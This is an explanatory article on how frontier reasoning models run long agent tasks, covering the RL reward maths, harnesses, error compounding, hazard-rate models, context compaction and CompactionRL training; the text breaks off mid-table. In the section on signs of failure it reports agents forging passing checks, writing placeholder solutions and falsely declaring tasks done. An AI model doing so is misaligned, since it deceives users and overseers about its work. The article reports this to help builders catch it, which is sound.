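# Long-horizon operation and parallel thinking in frontier reasoning models

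## What long runs and parallel thinking are

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it. In the first years of wide use, people mostly asked these models questions and got replies within seconds. In 2026 the most capable models also work on one task for hours or days, writing out reasoning, running programs, reading the results and revising their work. Developers also let a model follow several lines of reasoning on a problem at once, or divide a project among many copies of it. All of these methods use more of what researchers call test-time compute, the computation used on a task after the model's training is over.

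### Tokens, reasoning and rewards

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. A page of English is several hundred tokens. The model produces one token at a time, each based on the text before it. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. It has to hold the instructions, any documents, the output of any program the model has run, and everything the model has written so far. Current windows commonly hold between about 200,000 and about a million tokens, which is a few novels' worth of text, and a project of several days involves far more.

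Each token a language model writes depends on the earlier ones, so the model can use its own writing as scratch paper. A reasoning model is a language model trained to do this by writing out intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts.

They do this by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kind of attempt that scored well. For reasoning models much of the scoring is automatic. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel-R1*, describe this variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as one that scores only the outcome, with a check that a computer can make, so that nobody has to grade the separate steps or train a second model as a judge. The algorithm in their experiments, Group Relative Policy Optimization, has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer with the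 rest. If rᵢ is the reward of answer i, r̄ the average reward of the group and σ the standard deviation, then the "advantage" of the answer is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. Take eight answers, of which two are right and earn 1 while six are wrong and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. When all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs questions at the edge of what the model can do, and it needs answers that a machine can check. Mathematics and programming supply those in quantity, which is probably one reason why the best-known long runs come from these two fields.

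### The agent loop

A reasoning model by itself only writes text. To act, it needs a harness (often called a "scaffold"), the software around the model that gives it tools, manages its memory and ends the run. The harness runs the model in a loop. On each turn, it sends the model the current context, and the model reasons in writing and then writes a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness runs the command and appends the output to the context, which the model uses to choose its next call. A model in such a loop is called an agent, and the full record of one run, including the reasoning, actions and tool outputs, is called its trajectory.

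One example is *MirrorCode*, a programming test that the research institute Epoch AI built with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own. The agent has to rebuild an existing program without its source code. It can run the original and see its output, and it has the documentation and some example tests. Epoch AI gives the model a shell, a text editor, a tool that runs its code against the visible tests, and a tool for submitting the result. The agent might run the original with an unusual argument, check the output, change its own code, run the tests, see which ones fail, and repeat this thousands of times. When the trajectory outgrows the context window, the harness uses compaction, replacing earlier parts with a summary so the run can continue. The current leaderboard allows each attempt 10 billion tokens and seven days.

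### Three meanings of "long"

People call a task long when it would take a person a long time. They call a run long when the model works for many hours, or when it uses many tokens or turns of the loop, even if it finishes quickly.

METR's time horizon for a model is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually half. A two-hour horizon describes the human labour that the model can replace, not how long it can work alone, a misreading that METR (2026) lists first. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks where they succeed, in large part because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go, and they have less to look up.

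A task's length in human time also depends on whether the work can be divided among people. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Its typical example of a task that really takes many hours is debugging a complex system, where each fix uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

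The three lengths can differ widely, as in the rewrite of Bun, a toolkit for JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model for most of the work. He thought a human team would have needed about a year. About 64 instances of the model did it in 11 days, according to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*. Before the new code replaced the old, the work used 690 million output tokens, 5.9 billion fresh input tokens, and 72 billion input tokens from a cache, a store of text the model had already processed (Willison, 2026).

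The run took 11 days, about 1/33 of the time in the human estimate. But if all 64 instances ran throughout, they did about 700 days of machine work, or nearly two years. The token count depends even more on what is included. Total tokens are over a hundred times output tokens because the model rereads its context at every turn of the loop. The human estimate is the least certain of these figures, since it is a guess about a job that nobody did by hand, and Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that he works at Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025.

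The ratio between a model's running time and the time a person would need varies by task. Claude Opus 4.7, working as a single agent, rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit called gotree in 14 hours, for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which at forty hours a week is 6 to almost 50 times as long. The gap is wider still for the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Anthropic announced. Anthropic's agents took 11 days and about six billion output tokens, while the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had received funding for five years of work towards the same goal, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

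### More computation, in series or in parallel

Serial computation extends one line of work. The model reasons for more tokens or repeats the agent loop more times, and every step can build on the ones before. Parallel computation runs several lines of work at once. Suppose one line takes ten minutes and a million tokens. Making it four times as long takes forty minutes and four million tokens, and the last ten minutes can draw on whatever work from the first thirty is still in the context window. Four parallel lines use the same number of tokens and finish in ten minutes, but they can't use each other's findings, and they produce four results where the user wanted one. Aggregation turns those results into one, through a vote, a check of each candidate, or a new answer that draws on them all.

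OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the company's first reasoning model, o1, reports both kinds of result. OpenAI tested o1 on AIME, a fifteen-problem exam for strong high-school mathematicians in the United States. In the serial case, accuracy rose smoothly as the model spent more time thinking, but the chart's scale for computation was logarithmic, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computation. In the parallel case, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems with one attempt each, 83% when OpenAI took the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% when it used a learned scoring function to pick the best of 1,000 attempts. It is impossible to tell how much of the last gain came from the extra attempts and how much from the scoring, since both changed at once.

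The gain from voting also varied a lot by subject. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, voting over 64 answers raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%. Voting helps when wrong answers differ from one another and right ones agree, but it cannot correct a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

Some work is also hard to split. The thousand separate mathematics problems can all be solved in parallel, but the debugging job mostly has to be done in order, because each fault comes to light only after the previous one is fixed. Large projects usually combine parallel and serial work. In the Bun rewrite, the instances ran side by side while each did serial work of its own.

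### Parallel reasoning and parallel agents

"Parallel" covers two different arrangements. In parallel reasoning, or parallel thinking, the model follows several lines of reasoning to produce one answer. The model that Zheng and colleagues trained writes normally until it produces a marker that opens a parallel block. It then pauses the main line and writes several paths at once from the same starting point, each without access to the others. Next, it condenses the paths into a summary and continues with both the paths and the summary in its context. It can do this several times before the final answer. The older and cruder form is to generate several complete answers and vote at the end. Zheng and colleagues object that this fixes in advance where the paths branch and join, regardless of what the model encounters while reasoning.

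Parallel agents are separate runs, each with its own context window, tools and trajectory, and often its own part of the job. In many systems, one agent acts as orchestrator, dividing the project, assigning the parts and combining the results. Agents share findings only through messages, files or other shared records. This separation is useful for checking work. In the Fermat run, agents usually checked whether a statement was true as written before another agent worked on it, which caught several false statements early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*.

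The context window limits parallel reasoning paths and parallel agents differently. In Zheng and colleagues' system, all the paths of one answer must return to a single context, so they compete for space. Sixty-four agents each have their own window, so together they can hold far more of a project than any one of them. But agents also act outside the model, so they can interfere with each other in ways that reasoning paths cannot. For example, two agents can edit the same file, or one can change code that another was relying on.

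### A short history

Current systems still use ideas from the early work on long runs and parallel thinking. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) built on chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user has a model write short reasoning steps before its answer. The method sampled varied reasoning paths for the same question and kept the most common answer. It needed no extra training and beat a single chain of thought on all four models in the study. In September 2024, o1 made long reasoning part of training. Through large-scale reinforcement learning, it learned to break hard steps into easier ones and to try another approach when the current one was not working. In July 2025, an advanced version of Google's Gemini Deep Think earned a gold-medal score of 35 out of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, within the contestants' 4.5-hour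 time limit. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, name parallel thinking among the techniques behind this result. Google's systems had scored 28 points the year before, but they took two to three days of computation and needed experts to translate the problems into formal language.

Published reports of runs lasting several days began to appear in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that a single attempt at one of the largest MirrorCode tasks had run for 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. In July OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an internal model that was designed to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. The Bun rewrite became public the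 same month, and the Fermat run, which used dozens of agents, followed in August. Apart from Epoch AI's, these accounts come mostly from the companies that make the models or from people who work for them. The most down-to-earth comparison with earlier systems also comes from a model maker, in Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier* (2026). Silas Alberti, whose company Cognition builds a software-engineering agent, told Anthropic that Fable 5 had worked for eight hours while he slept and made real progress. In his experience, earlier models stayed on task for "a couple of minutes, maybe an hour", and then drifted.

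## Why long runs fail

A run of a thousand steps gives a model a thousand chances to make a mistake, and one bad mistake can ruin the result. How far a model gets depends mostly on how many errors go uncaught and whether one error makes the next more likely.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the run. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting through two of them is p × p, and the chance of getting through all n is pⁿ. A model that is right 99% of the time at each step completes 100 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To find the number of steps at which the odds are even, set pⁿ = 0.5 and solve for n:

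n = ln 0.5 / ln p

For p = 0.99 this gives 69 steps, and for p = 0.999 it gives 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can hide progress on long tasks. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single questions, but it makes the feasible run ten times as long.

Real agents also fix some of their mistakes. Let r be the share of errors that the agent or its harness repairs before they do lasting damage. A step then ruins the run only if it goes wrong and the error also escapes repair, so the effective success rate of a step is

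p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)

With p = 0.99 and r = 0.9, p′ is 1 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999. Catching nine errors in ten has the same effect as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many, and the run length at which success and failure are equally likely rises from 69 steps to 693. The formula leaves out the extra steps that repairs take, and some errors can't be repaired, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

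Agents seem to be a long way from r = 0.9. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by Claude, GPT, Gemini and several open-weight models, with human annotators marking the first mistake in each. After a mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, but the rate was 72% for software engineering and 19% for tasks in a computer terminal. The software agents were no better at noticing their mistakes, and their own reasoning overlooked the error in 76% of cases. Rahman and colleagues attribute their higher success rate to the failing tests and error messages that software projects produce. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught their own mistakes in only about one run in seven.

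The two kinds of task differ in other ways, so feedback may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap suggests that a builder can raise r without changing the model, by giving the agent a test for errors to run after each change. This probably matters more for small models. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, made at least one explicit error in 79% of its runs on one tool-use benchmark and 96% on another, and had limited success in recovering by itself.

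### The half-life model

The pⁿ formula needs a count of steps, and steps vary in size. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, avoids the problem by measuring a task in skilled-human time, as METR does. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, assumes that every minute of human work carries the same risk of failure for the agent. In the language of survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, the agent has a constant hazard rate. If h is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length t is

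S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

Radioactive decay follows the same rule, so h can be called the agent's half-life. It equals METR's 50% horizon. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The 80% horizon follows from setting S(t) to 0.8, which gives

t/h = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

The agent should therefore be 80% reliable on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time, because its chance of completing three of the shorter tasks in a row is 0.8³, or about 51%. By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a half-life of ten hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

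Ord took the constant-hazard model's fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. In that data, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 0.25 of its 50% horizon. People seemed to do better. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would then imply about 6% success at twelve hours, but the human rate was still above 20%. People may be better at correcting themselves, or the difference may come from pooling data from strong and weak performers.

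In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to rise or fall with task length, and had found a falling hazard for every model. Taken at face value, this means that the longer an agent has worked on a task without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next hour.

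Another explanation, which Ord had already raised in a 2025 footnote, is that the test suite mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose the agent's half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and four hours on the rest. It fails 45% of the one-hour tasks. When the length doubles to two hours, it loses only 29% of its remaining successes, because it had already failed most of the hard tasks at one hour. The hazard appears to fall even though it is constant within every task.

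Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of the kind METR fits cannot separate the two explanations, and instead analyzes repeated runs of the same task. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, two runs of one task will tend to succeed or fail together, so how often they agree shows how much of the curve comes from the mix of difficulties. After this correction, none of METR's models showed a clearly falling hazard, and most of the frontier models showed a rising one. But in the newer of METR's two data sets, the rise appeared for nine of ten frontier models in the main analysis and for none when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on. The rise could also occur because longer tasks are harder for agents per minute of human work, even if the hazard stays constant during a run.

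The half-life is still a useful rule of thumb near the 50% horizon. Far from that horizon, estimates depend mostly on the choice of curve. The Weibull curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, but Ord notes that their estimates of the 99% horizon differ by a factor of twenty.

### Errors that breed errors

Both models so far leave out any effect of one error on the next. Sinha and colleagues tested for one with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each language model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn they supplied one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they answered without reasoning in writing, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, saw its chance of an error-free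 record fall below 50% within 15 turns. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's accuracy fell from turn to turn because the context grew longer or because it contained mistakes. They rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Their tentative explanation is that training teaches a language model to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and the most likely continuation of a history full of errors contains more errors. Models with over 200 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) were nearly perfect at turn 100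 after a correct history, but they also got worse when the history contained mistakes.

With reasoning switched on, earlier errors no longer lowered the accuracy of Qwen3 models, which held steady at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Other remedies worked less well. Asking the model to recheck its total each turn used up the context window, and the rechecks contained errors. Showing it only the most recent turns helped a lot, but this only suits tasks where older turns don't matter. Taking a majority vote over several answers made little difference.

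Sinha and colleagues tested models from 2025, and the 2026 evidence comes from experiments with different designs. Small open-weight models clearly still have the problem. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), leaving a small code model's own failed program in its context lowered its score by 6.1 percentage points. Adding solved examples of other tasks did not lower the score, so the extra length did not cause the drop. The effect had largely disappeared in a 7-billion-parameter model. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that seven open-weight models tended to repeat wrong answers from earlier in a conversation, and did so more as the wrong answers accumulated.

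Reasoning does not fully solve the problem either. *Contextual Drag* (2026) gave models a wrong draft solution to the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, did far worse than with no draft, even when it had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. Nvidia's Nemotron models partly recovered in those cases, and some did better than they had without a draft.

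The closest test on recent proprietary models is *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026). The team stopped agents at 319 points where they had saved a wrong value, such as the wrong venue in a weekly plan, then had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from the same state with different versions of the history. With a truthful note that named the error and gave the right value, the models got 66% of the next few entries right, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length. When the team instead rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the right value in the first place, the share fell from 50% to 44%, even though the right value was there to copy.

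Self-conditioning alone doesn't explain this result, because the cleaner history should then have helped. Instead, it concealed a fault that was still in the saved plan. The two edits also differ in position and apparent author, so the experiment can't show exactly which difference caused the result. Even so, it is fairly safe to recommend that a harness editing a history, whether to repair or compact it, keep a record of any error whose effects are still present.

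It is not yet clear whether the frontier reasoning models of 2026 self-condition in Sinha and colleagues' sense, but their scores still fall as tasks get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write programs for 3D scenes in which one event sets off the next. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was roughly a fifth of its score on short sequences. The decline was much smaller when the same model worked in OpenAI's Codex harness, so the software around a model accounts for part of the problem.

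Errors also tend to follow other errors. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step in software engineering and 5.3% in terminal work. After a wrong step, they got 40.4% and 58.1% wrong. This is only a correlation, since nobody deliberately introduced the errors. Several mistakes in a row may just mean that the agent has reached a hard part of the task, or that it is building on a file it has already damaged.

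### Where the trouble starts

The most noticeable mistakes in a failed run often result from earlier ones. For example, an agent might wrongly assume early on that a program is installed, then issue twenty commands that fail as a result. Rahman and colleagues used AI judges to sort 6,967 mistakes by type, and 45% were faulty actions, such as invalid commands or needless repetition. Only about a third of these were fresh errors, meaning they didn't stem from an earlier mistake, compared with roughly 70 to 75% of mistakes in reasoning, in memory and about the available tools. Fresh errors fell from 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar pattern in 1,794 coding runs, where the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later.

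Someone debugging a failed run should read backwards from the first visible symptom to the last unchecked assumption. This won't always reveal one decisive mistake, because about 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, and the judges agreed only moderately on which errors were new. General-purpose models are not yet a good option for this search. The best of six frontier models located the first mistake in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the terminal runs.

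### Signs of failure in a trajectory

An agent that loses track of the plan may drop a requirement, pursue a goal that the user has since changed, or carry a wrong figure forward. If the lost requirement was a safety limit, the consequences can be much worse than a failed task. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) warns that a single run can combine a forgotten constraint, a false assumption and accumulated errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested one small part of the problem by having Qwen3-8B process 400 ledger records and number each one. The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps, but when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, it lost count in all 20 runs. In another test, Serval changed the count by ten, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the true count came before every message,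 the model returned to the right number within two steps.

This was a small model without reasoning, so frontier agents may do far better. But the remedy is easy to implement. The harness can keep the requirements and the progress count in a file, calculate the count from the finished work rather than from the agent's reports, and repeat both to the agent regularly.

Repeated work is easier to spot, because the same tool call appears again with the same arguments. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) traces this repetition in small models to the text of the failed call, which the model tends to copy, rather than to the error message after it. A builder can count identical calls with no change to files or data between them, which excludes good practice such as rerunning the tests after an edit.

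An agent can also make the opposite mistake and skip an item it wrongly believes it has already dealt with, which leaves fewer traces. Serval's model had to flag duplicate records, and in one set of runs it wrongly flagged 1 of 3,860 new records in the first 200 steps and 39 of 3,740 in the next 200. Comparing the list of finished items with the original input will catch skipped items.

Agents also declare success too early. In Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment, agents announced that they were done in 1,074 of 1,350 runs, but in 393 of those runs, more than a third, the saved data contained a wrong value. A tool had confirmed only that each of these values was stored, not that it was right. The last step of a failed run often looks correct by itself, as it did in 84% of the failed software and terminal runs in Rahman and colleagues' collection. Some agents wrote placeholder solutions or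 forged a passing check, mostly on open-ended tasks with no automatic test. To catch false claims of success, builders can have the harness test the final files or database whenever an agent says it is done, using tests that the agent can't edit.

There is much less evidence on agents giving up. For *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026), reviewers classified 50 failed runs by hand for each combination of method and data set. Under a planning method that reduced bad early choices, loops and premature stops made up a larger share of the remaining failures, which doesn't mean that they became more common. Benchmark scores rarely show whether an agent gave up or ran out of time. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which had a three-hour limit per task, GPT-6 Astra led by finishing 37 of 77 tasks, and several weaker models earned substantial partial credit on unfinished tasks, but the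 scores don't show why the unfinished runs ended. A harness can show this if it logs why each run ended, how much of the budget was left and which requirements were still open. When an agent has stopped with half its budget unused and tests still failing, the obvious thing to try is restarting it with the list of failing tests.

Finally, an agent may use a very long context poorly, contradicting an earlier result or missing something still in its window. This can begin well before the window is full. Late in its runs, Serval's model missed 20 of 80 duplicates whose originals were 150 records back, against 4 of 100 whose originals were at most 40 back, though the context never filled more than about 60% of the window. Distance can't be the only cause, because the model missed only 8 of 80 when the originals were 300 records back. A builder can test for the problem by replaying a failed late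 step with only the relevant text in the context. If the agent succeeds, it was capable of the step and the rest of the context was interfering.

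## Carrying a task past the context window

A project of several days can fill even a million-token window many times over. Each time, the harness has to select what stays in context, what goes into storage and what to discard. Any of these choices can remove information that a later step needs.

### The procedure

A harness should compact before the window is full. The model needs room to write the summary, and OpenAI's developer guide warns that the text sent to its separate compaction service must itself fit in the window. Compacting much earlier may also help, because answers get worse as a conversation grows, a reason Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives for keeping the context small. Default triggers differ. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Compaction* put the trigger at 150,000 tokens. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has a mode that starts removing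 old content at 90% of the window.

Anthropic now recommends that developers request the summary from their own code instead of having a fixed threshold trigger it. The code can then compact the context just after the agent has finished a subtask and passed its tests, when there is little half-done work to describe. It can also have the summary written in the background while the agent keeps working.

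The summary must contain enough for a reader who has seen nothing else to take over the work. The default prompt in Anthropic's *Context editing* covers the task and its constraints, the state of the work, discoveries, next steps, and any user preferences or promises made to the user. Discoveries include which approaches failed and why, so that the agent doesn't try them again.

*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that poor summaries tend to give the wrong diagnosis for a failure, present a temporary debugging change as the final solution, or describe the task as finished because the tests pass when a requirement is still unmet. In one run, the summary listed a database failure as current although a later test had succeeded, and the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed. A harness can guard against this by rerunning the tests after each compaction and putting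 the new results next to the summary.

Information that must stay exact belongs in files outside the context window. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares a task that spans several context windows to a software project staffed in shifts, where each engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift. In Anthropic's harness, a first agent turns the user's request into a list of features and creates a progress file, a setup script and a Git repository, which stores every version of the code. Each feature has a flag that records whether it passes its tests. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, Anthropic's engineers kept the list in JSON, a rigid data format, because their models were less likely to overwrite it.

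After a compaction, the model typically resumes with its standing instructions, the summary and an exact copy of the last few turns. Li and colleagues keep the last two turns and tell the model to rely on those turns rather than the summary for the latest state. An agent that starts a new session can run the setup script, read the progress file, rerun the tests and pick one unfinished feature.

The harness may also have to restore tools. When OpenAI's service compacts automatically, it carries over tools added during the run, but a developer who triggers compaction by hand has to supply them again. To recover from a crash, the harness needs a log of every event stored outside itself. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service in which a replacement harness fetches this log and continues from the last event.

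The harness should check progress against the feature list and the tests more than against the summary. ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025) reports that agents without such a structure left features incomplete, repeated work or ended the project too early. Anthropic responded by having the coding agent work in small increments, test the product in a real browser and leave the code in a clean state at the end of each session. By April 2026, its engineers had also split planning, writing and evaluation among separate agents. People still have to calibrate the evaluator's scoring at the start, according to InfoQ (2026).

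### An example with eleven compactions

Take a task that adds 2 million tokens of reasoning, commands and tool output to the context. The harness compacts at 180,000 tokens, and each summary is 10,000 tokens long. The first window holds 180,000 tokens of work. Every later window starts with the summary and has room for 170,000 more, so the number of compactions is

(2,000,000 − 180,000) / 170,000 ≈ 10.7

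which rounds up to 11. If each compaction has a 2% chance of losing a vital fact, and one lost fact ruins the run, the share of runs that stay intact is 0.98¹¹, or about 80%. This is the same compounding as with errors in single steps. At a 5% chance of loss, only 57% of runs survive.

If the agent can recover three out of four lost facts from its files or the log, which are stored outside the context, the effective loss per compaction falls to 0.5% and about 95% of runs stay intact. A bigger window also helps. If compaction happened at 900,000 tokens, a run would need only two compactions, and a 2% loss at each would leave 96% of runs intact. But each summary would then have to condense about five times as much text into the same 10,000 tokens, so the loss per compaction would probably exceed 2%.

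The 2% is an assumption, and the real figure surely varies by task and by fact. The user's original request has to survive all eleven summaries, while a file name from the last hour may have to survive only one. A harness can remove the risk of losing the request by putting the original back after every compaction.

### Other ways to make room

Compaction works on any kind of content and preserves the thread of the work, but its results depend heavily on which model writes the summary. Li and colleagues had GLM-4.7-Flash do the work while different models wrote its summaries. They used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems in open-source software that uses tests to check the agent's repair. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 50.5% with its own summaries, 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B and 49.0% with those by Qwen3-30B-A3B. Anthropic recommends compaction for work that leaves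 files behind and has measurable progress, but advises against it when the agent must recall early details precisely or track the exact state of many variables. OpenAI's summaries are encrypted and not meant for people to read, which is a drawback for anyone who needs to audit a run.

Clearing old tool results takes less compute, because no model has to write anything. By default, Anthropic's version starts clearing when the context reaches 100,000 tokens. It keeps the three most recent results and replaces older ones with a note that they were removed, so the model can still see which calls it made. This works well for file contents and search results, which the agent can usually fetch again, but poorly for one-off measurements. Clearing also invalidates the cache of text the model has already processed, so it is better to clear a lot at once.

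Anthropic found in 2025 that clearing old results from the context improved performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29%, and by 39% when the model could also save notes to files. In a separate test with 100 turns of web search, clearing cut token use by 84%. Anthropic ran both tests itself, and search may be the task where clearing helps most, since most of what a search returns isn't needed later.

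External notes keep facts exact and survive a crash. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the model writes to a directory of files and reads them back when it needs them, and it gets a warning to save what matters before the harness clears old results. In the Fermat project, a shared graph of theorems served a similar purpose. But notes only help if the agent wrote down the right thing and later looks for it. Anthropic's engineers point out that it is hard to know which tokens future turns will need. Their managed service therefore keeps the complete log outside the window, and the agent can reread any part of it, such as the events just before an action. I expect the log to matter most for facts that seemed unimportant when the summary was written.

 

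Sub-agents keep raw material out of the main context from the start. A sub-agent might read forty files in its own context window and return a one-page summary. However, it starts with only the information in its instructions, and its summary is lossy too. For mechanical work, the model can instead write code that makes a series of tool calls and returns only the relevant result.

The simplest option is a window that holds the whole run. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) compared a 128,000-token window with four successive 32,000-token windows, using the small model Qwen3.5-4B. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that the agent answers by searching a fixed collection of documents, the model scored 49.2% with the large window and 40.7% with the small ones. On SWE-bench Verified, the scores were 49.8% and 45.8%. Li and colleagues found no such gap with the larger GLM-4.5-Air,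 but their compacted runs could use about twice as many tokens as the uncompacted ones. But large windows take more compute per turn, and a 2-million-token task does not fit in most of them.

These methods combine well, and a reasonable order is to clear whatever the agent can fetch again, store whatever must stay exact, and summarize the rest. The arrangement is also worth retesting with each new model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as its context window filled, so Anthropic's engineers added resets that gave it a fresh context. Claude Opus 4.5 did not do this, so the resets were no longer needed.

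### Training on long runs

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to work across compactions. On long tasks, the reward for each attempt, or rollout, is sparse. An agent that spends 200 turns and two compactions repairing a program receives only one reward at the end, 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, regardless of which turn caused the failure. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares a group of answers to the same question, normally gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so it discourages the good early steps of a failed attempt along with the mistake that caused the failure.

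An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), assigns credit more finely. It trains a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward from the current context. If V(xₜ) is the prediction before token t, rₜ the reward at that token and γ a discount for later rewards, the surprise at that token is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ)

Suppose the critic puts the chance of success at 0.6 before the agent deletes a file and at 0.3 afterwards. Without discounting, the surprises over that command add up to −0.3, even if the agent later recovers. The advantage of a token adds up the surprises from there on, with weights that shrink at a rate set by λ, a number between 0 and 1:

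Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Compaction complicates credit assignment because it splits a rollout into segments with different contexts. The reward comes in the last segment, but the choice that decided the outcome may have been made in the first segment or in a summary written in between.

Long rollouts also take a lot of compute and vary in how long they take. GRPO can't use any attempt in a group until the slowest one finishes. Meanwhile the model keeps changing, so the finished attempts come from an increasingly outdated version of it. Li and colleagues' larger training run took 23 hours on 64 Nvidia H800 processors and covered 11,092 rollouts. Each rollout had about 40,000 generated tokens, far fewer than a task lasting several days would generate.

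### CompactionRL

In CompactionRL (Li et al., July 2026), GLM-4.5-Air trains with an 80,000-token context window. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, it writes a summary and continues from that summary and the last two turns. This compaction happens at most three times per rollout.

The final reward applies to both the actions and the summaries, so the model learns to act and summarize together. Li and colleagues chose not to score summary quality separately, because a hand-made score might not reflect which details the agent will need. They use PPO with one rollout per task, so training doesn't have to wait for a group of rollouts to finish.

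They also changed how they add up the loss, the quantity that training reduces. Suppose a stretch of work has 20,000 tokens and the summary after it has 1,000. If each segment counted equally, a summary token would weigh twenty times as much as a work token, and a rollout with many compactions would count more than one with few. Token-level normalization divides the batch's total loss by its number of tokens, so every token has the same weight.

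The last change concerns the advantages. The training handles each segment separately and places the final reward at the end of each, which makes early segments look much closer to the outcome than they were. Cross-segment advantage estimation corrects for this by multiplying the advantage of each token in segment s by

(γλ)^N

where N is the number of tokens the model generated in all later segments. With γλ = 0.99998 and 50,000 later tokens, the factor is about 0.37. This is an approximation. An exact calculation would have to pass the critic's surprises back from later segments to earlier ones, and the segments could then no longer run through training in parallel.

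The table gives success rates for GLM-4.5-Air on one attempt per task, averaged over three evaluations. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of difficult tasks in a computer terminal.

| Training and use | SWE-bench Verified (200 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
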